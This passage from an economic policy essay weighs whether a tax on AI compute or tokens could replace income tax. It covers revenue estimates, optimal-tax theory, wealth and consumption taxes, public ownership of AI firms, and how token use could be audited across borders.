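Data centres' electricity use is growing far too slowly for a compute tax to replace income tax. British data centres used 41 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2020, an average rise of 9 per cent a year, according to Shah's figures. The forecast in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) implies worldwide growth of about 15 per cent a year.

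The four companies' investment, however, more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. That is growth of about 79 per cent a year, faster than the table requires. Anyone who had applied the same reasoning in 2024 would have badly underestimated spending in 2026.

But physical limits would soon constrain a tax base that had to grow from $740 billion to $16 trillion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $16 trillion would pay for more than 300 gigawatts of new data centres in one year. The IEA's 2030 figure of 1,000 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centres is equivalent to an average draw of 114 gigawatts. Companies would have to build nearly three times that every year and obtain enough chips and power stations to run it.

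Data centre developers have asked for 72.8 gigawatts of grid connections in Great Britain up to 2039. If they built everything and ran it at full power day and night, it would use about 640 terawatt-hours a year, more than two and a half times the electricity that Great Britain now draws from the grid. A tax of 53 pence per kilowatt-hour would then raise as much as income tax. But NESO does not expect all these projects to go ahead, and the industry told it that a data centre takes seven years on average to reach its full demand, so one that connected in 2027 would typically reach it in 2034.

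Money may run short before electricity does. The Next Web reported in October that the data centre building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more than their businesses bring in. Further growth therefore depends on lenders and shareholders, and shareholders have become nervous. The PHLX index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices make new data centres harder to finance, though they don't cancel those already under construction.

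*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) assumes a more ordinary growth rate of 20.5 per cent a year until 2030 for the data-centre investment it studies. If the four companies' spending grew at that pace until 2032, it would reach about $2.3 trillion. A 20 per cent tax would then raise about $380 billion, or 14 per cent of the present individual income tax. That is nearly as much as the American corporate income tax raises today.

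### Published estimates

Few advocates of AI taxes have published revenue estimates. The most detailed estimate, by Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, covers Senator Mark Warner's bill to deny AI data centres full expensing, the immediate deduction of equipment costs. They estimate the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy.

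The estimate depends on a guess about how much investment the bill would affect. The bill covers data centres that use at least 20 per cent of their capacity for AI and exempts those with a high environmental rating. The central case assumes that half of data centres meet the AI threshold and that a tenth of those otherwise covered are exempt, which leaves $65 billion of affected investment in 2027. Other assumptions produce revenue of between $17.5 billion and about $46.5 billion over the decade. Annual revenue in the central case starts at $6.9 billion and turns negative by 2034, because companies that deduct less at first deduct more later. The bill mainly brings tax payments forward, so it could not fund a government permanently.

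Senator Ron Wyden's proposal would create a lasting source of revenue by taxing data centres' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". The Senate staff paper does not estimate how much the tax would raise. To widen the base, the tax would also cover companies that use their own data centres and so have no sales to tax. For the biggest operators, officials would calculate a minimum figure for receipts based on the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. But the proposal would exempt small local operators and, for all but the largest companies, equipment installed before 2024.

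A 3 per cent tax on the $300 billion of sales estimated above would raise about $9 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of what the individual income tax raises. Osmonbekov reports that Casar's bill would start at 2 per cent of the value of tokens or 3 per cent of AI revenue, and raise those rates if unemployment went above 5 per cent. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 per cent on its use of tokens. If everybody paid that rate, the tax would raise about $30 billion a year.

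Michel's main objection to Wyden's tax is that a small charge on revenue can take a large share of profit. The model data centre makes a pre-tax profit of 15 per cent of revenue, or $33 million, so a 3 per cent charge of $6.6 million takes a fifth of it. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes take 80 per cent of the profit in Walczak's model, nothing would be left. This assumes that the operator pays the whole tax, but with demand as strong as it is now, operators would probably pass much of it on to customers. A 20 per cent rate could not come out of profits in this example, because it would cost $44 million a year and the data centre earns $33 million.

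There is even less evidence on how much a British compute tax could raise. *Taxing times*, a paper by the Oxford professor Ben Ansell for the British think tank IPPR, recommends a token tax without estimating its revenue, though it does estimate that a tax on gambling winnings would raise £1 billion to £3 billion. Ansell treats the token tax as a long-term measure that would probably need international cooperation, and he proposes other taxes for the next few years. The National (2026) nevertheless reported the paper under a headline suggesting that the token tax could fill Britain's fiscal gap.

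Existing taxes may gain more from AI than any of these new ones would raise. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to American federal revenue by 2030, 3.3 per cent above the official baseline. That is more than twenty times what a 3 per cent tax on today's AI sales would raise, and Congress would not have to pass anything. Gordon and Patel doubt that any tax on AI specifically would raise enough to change the course of the national debt. They also point out that the two usual aims of such a tax, raising revenue and slowing the use of AI, conflict because slowing use shrinks the tax base.

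### If AI spending grew to the size of the wage bill

All these calculations start from an economy in which people still do nearly all the work. Casar argues that a tax on AI would raise more money as AI spread and workers lost their jobs, even if the AI companies had not yet made a profit. The best defence of Blomfield's arithmetic extends this argument. If employers paid for AI instead of wages, the tax base could grow until it approached the present wage bill.

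Wages and salaries come to about £1.2 trillion a year in Britain and $13 trillion in the United States. If employers spent that much on AI and did not respond to the tax, a rate of 28 per cent would replace British income tax, and 21 per cent would replace the American one. With η at 1, the rates would be 39 and 26 per cent. These rates are similar to those workers pay now, because the government would be taxing the same money, spent on AI instead of wages.

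Employers would spend as much on AI as they now spend on wages only if AI companies could charge about as much as the workers cost. Suppose an AI system needs 7.5 million output tokens a day to do the £50,000 job from the earlier example. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, those tokens would cost $75,000 over 250 working days, which is close to what the employee costs. At DeepSeek's peak price of $3.96 per million, they would cost about $7,400. If the cheaper model could do the job, competition would shrink the tax base by nine tenths, even though no workers would be rehired. The employer or its customers would keep the difference.

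A government could respond with a higher rate. The table shows what Britain would need if AI replaced all present wages at various prices.

| Price of AI, as a share of the wages it replaces | Tax base | Rate needed, if use did not fall | Price including tax, as a share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1,220 billion | 28% | 128% |
| 50% | £610 billion | 55% | 78% |
| 25% | £305 billion | 111% | 53% |
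| 10% | £122 billion | 277% | 38% |

In the top row, which looks best for the prediction, the tax would undermine itself by leading employers to go back to hiring people. AI that already cost as much as people would cost 28 per cent more with the tax. Employers' National Insurance adds up to 15 per cent to the cost of a worker, which would not close that gap.

In one way, the bottom row is more plausible than it looks. An employer who can replace a £50,000 worker with £5,000 of AI would still save £31,000 after paying £14,000 in tax. If the only alternative to AI were a person, employers would hardly reduce their use of AI in response to the tax, and η would be close to zero. Cheap AI could therefore be taxed very heavily, with part of the saving going to the government instead of to employers and customers.

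In practice, the alternative to taxed AI would often be other AI. At a rate of 277 per cent, a company that got the same work from untaxed computing would cut its AI bill by nearly three quarters. It might run an open-weight model on its own machines, use a data centre abroad, or redesign its software to do the job with fewer tokens. Each of these reduces the tax base while the worker stays unemployed. So η would be low between AI and people but could be very high between taxed and untaxed AI.

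The tax base, British spending on AI, would also have to grow from £11 billion to the size of the wage bill by 2032. That means more than doubling every year for six years while the price of a given piece of work kept falling. If that price halved each year, the amount of work AI did would have to more than quadruple each year.

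## Whether compute is the right thing to tax

Companies mostly use compute to produce other goods and services, so many economists would advise against taxing it even if AI spending grew that fast and the tax could fund the state.

### The case against taxing the tools of production

The standard argument comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who asked in 1971 how a government should raise money when every tax changes somebody's behaviour. They showed that, under certain conditions, it should tax what people earn or what consumers buy, and let firms choose the cheapest way to produce. Economists call this result production efficiency.

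A firm that draws up wills might spend £60 on compute to produce one with AI, or £70 to produce it with clerks and ordinary software. If the government taxes compute at 30 per cent, the AI method costs £78 and the firm goes back to the clerks. The government collects nothing, and each will takes £10 more in resources to produce than it needs to. If the government instead puts a 20 per cent tax on the finished will, the customer pays £72 for one made with AI or £84 for one made by clerks. The firm keeps using AI and the government collects £12 per will.

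A lower tax on compute does less damage. At 10 per cent, this firm would stay with AI, at £66 a will including £6 in tax. But another firm, for which the two methods are closer in cost, would switch. Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, stresses in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that this would affect many firms, since almost every industry is becoming a user of compute. He also considers a subsidy for compute, because firms that use it learn things that help others, but he doubts that anyone could work out the right amount.

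A tax on business purchases can also compound. If three companies in a supply chain each sell an AI service to the next buyer, and each sale is taxed at 10 per cent, the final price can rise by as much as 33 per cent (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). One company that did all three jobs would pay the tax only once, so the tax would give companies a reason to merge. VAT avoids this by refunding businesses the tax they paid on their purchases.

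The argument's weak point is its assumption that the clerks would otherwise have been doing something useful. If they would have been unemployed, their time costs society much less than their wages, so the extra £10 is not all waste, and going back to them might be no loss at all. Diamond and Mirrlees would reply that a government worried about clerks should subsidise their wages directly. But their proof assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for every kind of labour, and real tax authorities know how much people earn, not which of them a machine could replace. Most serious arguments for taxing robots or AI start from this limit on what tax authorities know.

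### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood apply this theory to an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, and their answer depends on who consumes what the AI produces.

In what Korinek and Lockwood call the post-labour economy, people still own the machines and consume their output, but wages dwindle, and so does the most that a tax on labour can raise. They would replace it with taxes on consumption, which apply to whatever people spend, wherever the money came from. With a consumption tax of 25 per cent, £100 buys £80 worth of goods. That is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. In general, a consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to taxing both at τ / (1 + τ). When wages disappear, the part that falls on wealth remains. Since the rate is the same whether people spend now or in thirty years, the tax does not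 discourage saving.

Consumption tax rates would be high but imaginable. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a tax of about 37.5 per cent on all consumption would raise as much as all current American federal, state and local taxes. In Britain, where one percentage point on the main rate of VAT raises £9.9 billion, replacing income tax would take about 34 points if nobody changed what they bought. That would bring the main rate to 54 per cent, twice Hungary's 27 per cent, the highest in the European Union. People would certainly buy less and evade more, but the increase would still be far smaller than the 3,100 per cent tax on Britain's current AI spending that would be needed to replace income tax.

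At some point consumption taxes become too easy to escape, because customers pay cash or do for themselves what they used to buy. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. They accept that a government that reaches this limit may reasonably tax the normal return on capital too, including compute, as a second-best measure.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) sort the proposals for AI taxes by the same principle. A token tax on a household's chatbot is a consumption tax and suits the post-labour economy, provided that businesses are exempt. A tax on chips or data centres is a tax on capital, which they compare to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". TaxProf Blog's *How to Tax AI*, which reproduces a New York Times article by Peter Coy, illustrates Lockwood's distinction: the token tax would apply to using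 ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to build an advertising campaign.

That exemption leaves very little of Blomfield's idea. Albrecht points out that a token tax that exempts business use is an ordinary sales tax on AI services. Britain already has one, because people pay VAT on chatbot subscriptions. Albrecht also quotes Korinek telling the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant difference. This part of the theory supports Blomfield's view that taxes on labour will decline but contradicts his view of what should replace them.

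Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which would benefit if governments left compute untaxed. According to the editor's note to *The future of tax policy*, Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review it. The core of the argument is more than fifty years old, and economists with no link to an AI company also make it.

### When AI keeps what it produces

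Korinek and Lockwood's second stage supports Blomfield's prediction much more than their first. In their AGI economy, AI systems own the capital and put most of the output into more data centres, power stations and other projects of their own. Consumers buy little of that output, so a consumption tax would miss most of it. Taxes on AI capital, including compute, then become the main way for people to get a share.

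Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice of tax rate to harvesting a growing forest. Each year the government takes a share τ of the AI's capital and people live on it. The rest keeps growing. A higher τ gives people more this year, but leaves less capital to tax in every later year. Let β (beta) be how much people value next year's satisfaction compared with this year's. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the part of lifetime satisfaction that depends on the tax rate is

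ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of a bigger share each year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. Their sum is greatest when

τ = 1 − β

With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the best tax is 4 per cent of AI capital a year, however fast the AI economy grows. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when they need the money less. Under this assumption about satisfaction, the two effects cancel out.

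Korinek and Lockwood also give a version in which people are less willing to accept less now in return for more later. The best rate is about 11 per cent in that version if capital would grow by 20 per cent a year untaxed. A 4 per cent tax would take about a quarter of each year's growth and leave capital growing by 15 per cent a year, while an 11 per cent tax would take nearly two thirds and leave it growing by 7 per cent. People would receive 2.6 times as much in the first year under the higher rate, but after about 14 years they would receive more each year under the lower one.

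In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) doubts that the AGI economy is a problem for tax theory. He asks why AI systems would let anyone tax them if they were in charge. If people are still in charge, he thinks a tax on capital would be less radical than it sounds. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and he argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that the standard theory leaves out.

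Korinek and Lockwood also describe a version in which people are still in charge, but a few owners of AI are so rich that they don't want to consume more and reinvest almost everything. Today's data-centre boom looks a little like this, since some of the largest companies are investing more than they earn. But that money still goes to builders, engineers and suppliers' shareholders, who spend it and pay tax. For compute to be the right thing to tax by 2032, the economy would have to enter the post-labour stage and move beyond it within about five years.

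### Whether AI needs a tax of its own

Several American think tanks oppose any special tax on AI for the foreseeable future. ITIF disputes that machines have been shrinking the tax base. It says the share of total income that American workers lost went to housing and the self-employed, while the share earned by machinery and software did not grow. It calculates that labour's share, at about 57 per cent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, because economic growth makes up for smaller declines. Over the past 73 years, labour's share has fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year.

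That is good evidence against the claim that the collapse has already begun, but weak evidence about Blomfield's forecast that the future will be unlike the past 73 years. If labour's share halved by April 2032, it would fall by an average of 5.3 percentage points a year, and revenue would shrink by ITIF's own reckoning.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* compares a compute tax to cigarette taxes, which governments impose partly to reduce smoking. Reason argues that computing is not a vice, and that a tax meant to slow job losses would also slow medical research and translation. It also opposes a compute tax meant only to raise revenue, because it thinks nobody knows enough about the future economy to start rewriting the tax code. If that becomes necessary, it prefers heavier taxes on consumption or changes to how profits are taxed.

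The Tax Foundation objects that taxing compute would be a return to narrower taxes. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) explain in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the early United States relied on tariffs and duties on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Better technology later made it possible to tax nearly all income or spending at lower rates, and they argue that a tax on one product would give up that advantage. They also warn against a special fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The United States has a similar programme for workers displaced by trade, but few eligible workers use it, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff.

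A second Tax Foundation piece, *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, is less convincing. Muresianu argues that the tax code doesn't favour automation, because employers can deduct wages in full but can't always do so for equipment. This leaves out the taxes on the wages themselves. Even Albrecht, who strongly opposes a compute tax, quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's observation that a company with 1,000 workers pays more in total tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. Brynjolfsson would correct that imbalance before introducing a new tax.

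The best reply to all three think tanks is that waiting is risky. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), a blog post replying to Albrecht, accepts that the tax is inefficient but asks what a government should do if wages collapse suddenly and lenders lose confidence in its debt. Its plan starts with a 30 per cent VAT, a 2 per cent tax on land values and a 35 per cent corporate tax. It adds a compute tax only because those taxes still leave a gap of about a trillion dollars, and it would remove the compute tax once the crisis has passed. This is a reasonable case for drafting a compute tax bill in advance, but it treats the tax as a temporary last resort, whereas Blomfield expects it to fund government permanently.

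### Taxing capital in general

A more ambitious alternative is to tax all wealth. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). They argue that capital has not already taken over the whole economy because machines have needed people. When investors add machines but the number of workers stays the same, returns on capital fall because each new machine is worth less, and wages rise because each worker is worth more. If robots can run the machines, adding machines no longer has these effects.

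Everybody's income would then depend on what they own, and ownership is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich also save more and earn higher returns, the gap would keep widening. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop it.

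Albrecht (2026) answers in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers would end up paying this tax. Savers would rather spend their money than lend it for less than a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less and companies build fewer machines, until machines are scarce enough to earn that return after tax. Wages then fall because each worker has fewer machines to work with.

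A textbook model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose savers require a return of 4 per cent a year after tax, machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year, and the government takes 20 per cent of the net return. Savers then need 5 per cent before tax, so a machine has to bring in 15 per cent of its price each year, compared with 14 per cent without the tax. The table gives the long-run result, using Korinek and Lockwood's production function, for an economy like today's and for one in which nearly all income goes to capital.

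| | Labour's share 67% | Labour's share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the stock of capital | 10% | 50% |
| Fall in wages | 3% | 46% |
| Wages lost, per £100 of original output | £2.30 | £4.60 |
| Tax collected, per £100 of original output | £2.10 | £3.20 |

In both cases workers lose more than the government collects, so they would be worse off even if it gave them all the revenue. The loss is also larger where capital matters more. Albrecht's main point against Trammell and Patel is that the conditions that make capital accumulate fastest also make it shrink fastest under a tax. Investors couldn't escape a worldwide tax by moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

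This result holds only in the long run, and only if savers require a fixed minimum return, which Albrecht calls a benchmark and not a deep truth. Existing data centres will keep running after a new tax, so at first their owners bear most of the cost. In the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, labour earns nothing, so a tax could not lower wages. Albrecht thinks that outcome very unlikely. For labour to earn nothing, unless machines can replace people in every task, capital would have to keep earning more than its cost however much of it there was. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, each new machine would for ever have to earn 33 per cent a year.

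The two sides disagree less about revenue than they appear to in their essays. In a passage added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that in an economy run on capital alone, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency. They also admit that a capital tax would slow growth, and by more than it does today. They still prefer it, mainly because a consumption tax would leave ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, concentrated among very few people. That is a serious reason to tax wealth, but it has little to do with how to fund public services such as hospitals.

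Neither side has a reason to single out compute. Trammell and Patel want to tax the owner of a shopping centre as well as the owner of a data centre, and if only one were taxed, savers would invest in the other instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues more moderately that governments should rely more on taxing capital relative to labour, even if AI automates only part of the economy. Gordon and Patel would make this shift through existing American taxes, for example by raising the rates on company profits and capital gains.

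### Taxing only the excess

Nearly all economists like taxes on economic rent, which is income beyond what is needed to make an activity happen. If a company would build a data centre for an 8 per cent return but earns 25 per cent, the government can take much of the difference and the company will still build. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, data sets that nobody can reproduce, and monopoly profits as likely sources of rent in an AI economy. They add that chip makers may be earning large rents, in which case taxing their excess profits would do far less harm than taxing the owners of chips.

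Rent is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose investors put £100 million into each of ten AI start-ups, nine fail, and the tenth is worth £1.2 billion. The investors have made 20 per cent overall, but a tax authority that looked only at the winner would see a gain of £1.1 billion on £100 million. If it took 90 per cent of that gain, the investors would have £210 million left from the £1 billion they put in, and little reason to fund another ten.

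A corporation tax with full expensing avoids part of this problem because it doesn't tax the normal return. But it would treat the ten start-ups fairly only if the government also refunded tax on the nine failures, which governments seldom do in full. Muresianu recommends this kind of corporate tax for AI profits, and Britain and the United States already have something fairly close to it. But Gordon and Patel warn that substantial revenue from windfall profits may be years away.

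Rents also provide the best argument for taxing compute while people are still the consumers. Korinek and Lockwood show that if consumption taxes cannot be raised further, and officials cannot separate rent from the normal return, the best tax rate on the two together is higher than the best rate on ordinary capital alone. Some of what data centres earn today may well be rent, since chips and grid connections are scarce. But such scarcity usually ends when suppliers catch up, and the tax would then fall entirely on the normal return.

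Land is the safest source of rent to tax, because nobody can move it or decide to make less of it. But its rent is too small to replace income tax. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at no more than about 5 per cent, which is the most that a tax on that income could raise.

### Owning part of the companies

The government could also take a share of the companies themselves. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they justify it partly on the grounds that millions of copyrighted works were used without authorisation to build AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders used their framework for a bill that would give the public half of the largest companies' AI businesses, according to TaxProf Blog's *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America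 Needs* (2026). A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. It would pay no cash, but its existing owners would hold half of the company instead of all of it.

Supporters can point to precedents. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) repeats Bearer-Friend and Polcz's examples of public funds that own private companies, such as the funds of Norway, Alaska and California's public employees. *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* (LPE Project) cites a precedent for paying tax in something other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds.

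The shares would insure a finance ministry against losing income tax revenue. If AI takes over most work, that revenue falls, but the shares should rise sharply in value. The fund would earn little if AI disappoints, but people would still have jobs and pay income tax. Korinek and Lockwood consider this a strong argument for public shareholding, which also avoids counting chips or tokens.

LPE Project estimates that the public stake under Sanders's plan would be worth $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, it would bring in $280 billion, about a tenth of what the American individual income tax raises. That is far more than any of the compute taxes now before Congress could raise, but the estimate depends on the stock market. If these companies' shares fell by a quarter, as chip shares did in October and November 2026, the stake would lose $1.75 trillion.

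One objection is that investors would not believe the tax was a one-off. A surprise levy on existing companies can't undo investments they have already made, but anyone founding a new company would worry that the government would later take half of it too. Another objection, from Coy's article, is that a fund that owns half of an AI company gains when the share price rises, so its managers would have to decide how to vote when a safety rule would protect the public but reduce profits.

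### Steering AI towards helping workers

All these proposals assume that AI will replace workers, and aim to share the proceeds. Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz ask instead whether governments could influence the kind of AI that companies build. An early version of their paper *Steering Technological Progress* (2020) gives intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of an innovation that is good for workers. An inventor choosing between an assistant and a replacement has no reason to consider how the choice affects other people's wages, but a tax on replacements would create one.

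Departing from production efficiency can be worthwhile here, because compensating the losers afterwards is costly and governments often fail to do it. In the 2026 version, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering does more good where the safety net is less efficient. They also find that as technology devalues labour, the benefit of steering rises at first, but beyond a certain point it falls and governments do better to redistribute income.

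A compute tax is a poor way to steer firms toward AI that assists workers rather than replaces them, because the same chips can run both kinds and the tax would make both more expensive. A hiring subsidy or a cut in National Insurance would encourage firms to keep people without anyone having to classify software as one or the other.

Other models support a tax on machines only for a time, or only in some circumstances. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) finds that governments should tax robots while today's routine workers, who are too far into their careers to retrain, are still working. The best tax is zero once those workers retire. In the model in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, robots replace routine workers but help everyone else, and the best policy can be either a tax or a subsidy.

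*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which some people are better at office work and others at manual work. In the model, the government should subsidise AI while office workers earn more, because AI narrows the pay gap by competing with them. Once AI has lowered office pay so far that office workers begin to consider manual jobs, more AI makes inequality worse, and the government should tax it. The condition for a tax is unusually easy to check. If solicitors start retraining as electricians in large numbers because the pay is better, the case for taxing AI will be much stronger than it is now.

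Steering sits awkwardly with Blomfield's prediction in any case. If a tax succeeded in keeping people in well-paid work, income tax would survive.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Much of this dispute comes from disagreement over whether more machines still raise workers' pay. The key measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, capital's share of income grows as machines accumulate. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not substitute easily for labour. But the studies end in 2017, so none covers language models.

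Pay need not fall even if the elasticity is above 1, as Michel emphasises, because wages can grow while labour's share shrinks. Korinek, in *Korinek Memo on Steering Progress*, worries about a different case, in which people lose their jobs and move to worse, lower-paid ones. So far the British figures fit Michel's description better, since average pay is still rising. If pay began to fall in the occupations that use AI most while output there kept growing, Albrecht's warning about taxing capital would be much weaker.

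Nobody knows how much consumption tax people would accept, either. The post-labour argument for not taxing compute depends on governments being able to raise that tax a long way. If evasion became rampant once VAT reached 30 per cent, the limit Bayesian Investor assumes, Britain could add only 10 points to its main rate. That would bring in about £99 billion, less than a third of what income tax raises, and taxes on capital would have to cover some of the rest.

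The case for making compute the main tax base depends on how much of the economy's output goes to data centres rather than consumers. Consumption is still about two thirds of American income, by Korinek and Lockwood's figures. If that share kept falling and data centres absorbed the difference, a consumption tax would miss a growing share of the economy, and Blomfield's choice of tax would start to make sense.

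## Collecting the tax when the computers are abroad

Even if compute became the right thing to tax, a government could tax only the machines and payments that its laws can reach. Suppose a London consultancy replaces two analysts with an AI model, for which it pays an American company £100,000 a year. The model runs in a data centre in Norway. The AI company pays £50,000 to the data centre's owner, spends £30,000 on its own staff and other costs, and keeps £20,000 as profit. The table shows which country would collect each of several possible taxes. Only the American profit tax and VAT exist today.

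| Tax | Calculation | Who collects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the data centre's sales | 20% of £50,000 | Norway | £10,000 |
| American federal tax on the AI company's profit | 21% of £20,000 | United States | £4,200 |
| 20% on the customer's purchase, with no refund | 20% of £100,000 | Britain | £20,000 |
| VAT at 20%, with the usual refund | £20,000 − £20,000 | Britain | nothing |
| 2% on the AI company's sales to British customers | 2% of £100,000 | Britain | £2,000 |

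If the analysts earned £50,000 each, the Treasury used to collect about £34,500 a year in income tax and National Insurance on their combined salaries. None of these taxes would replace all of that, and only the taxes on what the customer pays would raise any money for Britain.

Britain can't simply tax the American company's profit. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) explains that international rules generally let a country tax a foreign company only on profits related to physical activity within its borders. A London sales office would make little difference, because Britain could tax the profit from the office's own work but not from a model the parent company owns. Even the United States might not collect its £4,200. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies, like other multinationals, can transfer ownership of their digital assets to an affiliate in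 a low-tax country.

### Whether data centres would move

Britain could tax the data centres within its borders, but the tax would not apply to the consultancy's purchase, and it might persuade companies to build elsewhere. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* warns that badly structured taxes can drive data centres away and cost local governments a major source of revenue. Most American states seem to agree, since they exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. But Santa Clara County, where taxes on data centres are very heavy, is still one of the busiest data-centre locations in the country. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that taxes affect where inventors and innovative firms settle, but this is weaker evidence about data centres, which need a lot of power and land.

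If the tax is modest, the price of power and the speed of building probably matter more than the tax in deciding where to put a data centre. At the British and American electricity prices used earlier, one drawing 100 megawatts all year would cost about £150 million more to power in Britain than in America, equivalent to a yearly tax of 4 per cent of what it costs to build. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) concedes that energy bills and planning constraints hold back investment and that the grid has not kept up with demand. Developers have nonetheless asked for many gigawatts of British grid connections.

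In Walczak's model of a data centre, a year's pre-tax profit is five times the annual cost of a 3 per cent tax on revenue, so the profit from opening a year earlier would cover the tax for five years. An operator choosing between a quick connection in a taxed country and a slow one in an untaxed country would therefore often take the quick one.

Even on the highest forecast for 2030, replacing income tax as Blomfield predicts would take a tax of £13 per kilowatt-hour, and no advantage in land or speed could make up for that. AI that does office work can also run almost anywhere. A signal crosses the Atlantic and returns in under a tenth of a second, a delay that hardly matters when a system spends an hour on a report. Most employers, unlike some hospitals and defence contractors, don't have to keep their data in Britain. Existing buildings would remain, but their chips wear out or go out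 of date within several years, and the owners could install the replacements abroad.

### Taxing tokens where people use them

Irwin and colleagues want to tax AI where people use it, mainly because AI companies can move their computing abroad. They argue that if a country raises its company taxes or taxes automation, these companies may run their models in data centres in low-tax countries. A tax on operations has the same problem, because the operations happen wherever the chips are. If a company moves its chips out of Greece or Argentina, its customers are still there, so those countries can still tax their use of AI.

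Countries that use AI but host little of it would gain most from taxing its use. Irwin and colleagues borrow the terms "Compute North" for the few rich countries that have most of the advanced chips and "Compute South" for the countries that have to rent them. If worldwide AI sales are $300 billion and a country without data centres accounts for 1 per cent of them, a 10 per cent token tax would raise $300 million a year there if it covered every sale, while a tax on data centres would raise nothing. Britain has data centres, but it would also gain from taxing use because the leading models are American.

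The proposed tax would not apply to the London consultancy, however, because it exempts business purchases. To replace taxes on wages, a government would have to drop that exemption and keep only its method of collection.

That method relies on cloud companies, which rent out computing. They already record how much compute each client uses and whether it is for training or inference. Irwin and colleagues would require them to log tokens as well, while protecting customers' privacy, and to report each AI company's tax bill to the government. The cloud company would check the token count in up to three stages:

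- **A black-box audit** compares the AI company's reported count with the logs and with what an outsider can see of its requests and answers.
- **A norm tax** applies if that fails. The government charges for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses, whatever the company reports. Norway does something similar with oil, which it taxes at an official price.
- **A white-box audit** is the last resort. The company has to show outside auditors how its model generated the tokens, including any hidden reasoning.

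If the norm for a model were 3,000 tokens per request, for example, a company that handled 10 million requests would pay tax on 30 billion tokens even if it had reported 12 billion. A company that used unusually few tokens per request would therefore pay too much. Irwin and colleagues accept that only the white-box audit would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two stages. The system would have to start with this audit, although it is meant as a last resort and AI companies are likely to resist it most because it exposes their trade secrets.

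### Ways around a token tax

An AI company could under-report its token count because the same sentence can be cut into tokens in more than one valid way. The company could bill customers for a long version and report a short one. It could also secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Irwin and colleagues hope researchers can develop hidden marks in a model's output that reveal the type of model and the number of tokens, or sealed areas of a chip that can prove which program ran.

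Much of this system may be unnecessary for ordinary sales. The tax on these is a percentage of the bill, so officials could compare the tax return with customers' invoices and bank payments, as they do for other sales taxes. Token audits matter more where usage has no separate price, as with subscriptions and free services. The audits also depend on an independent record-keeper, but Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that fills both roles, but it would then be checking its own records.

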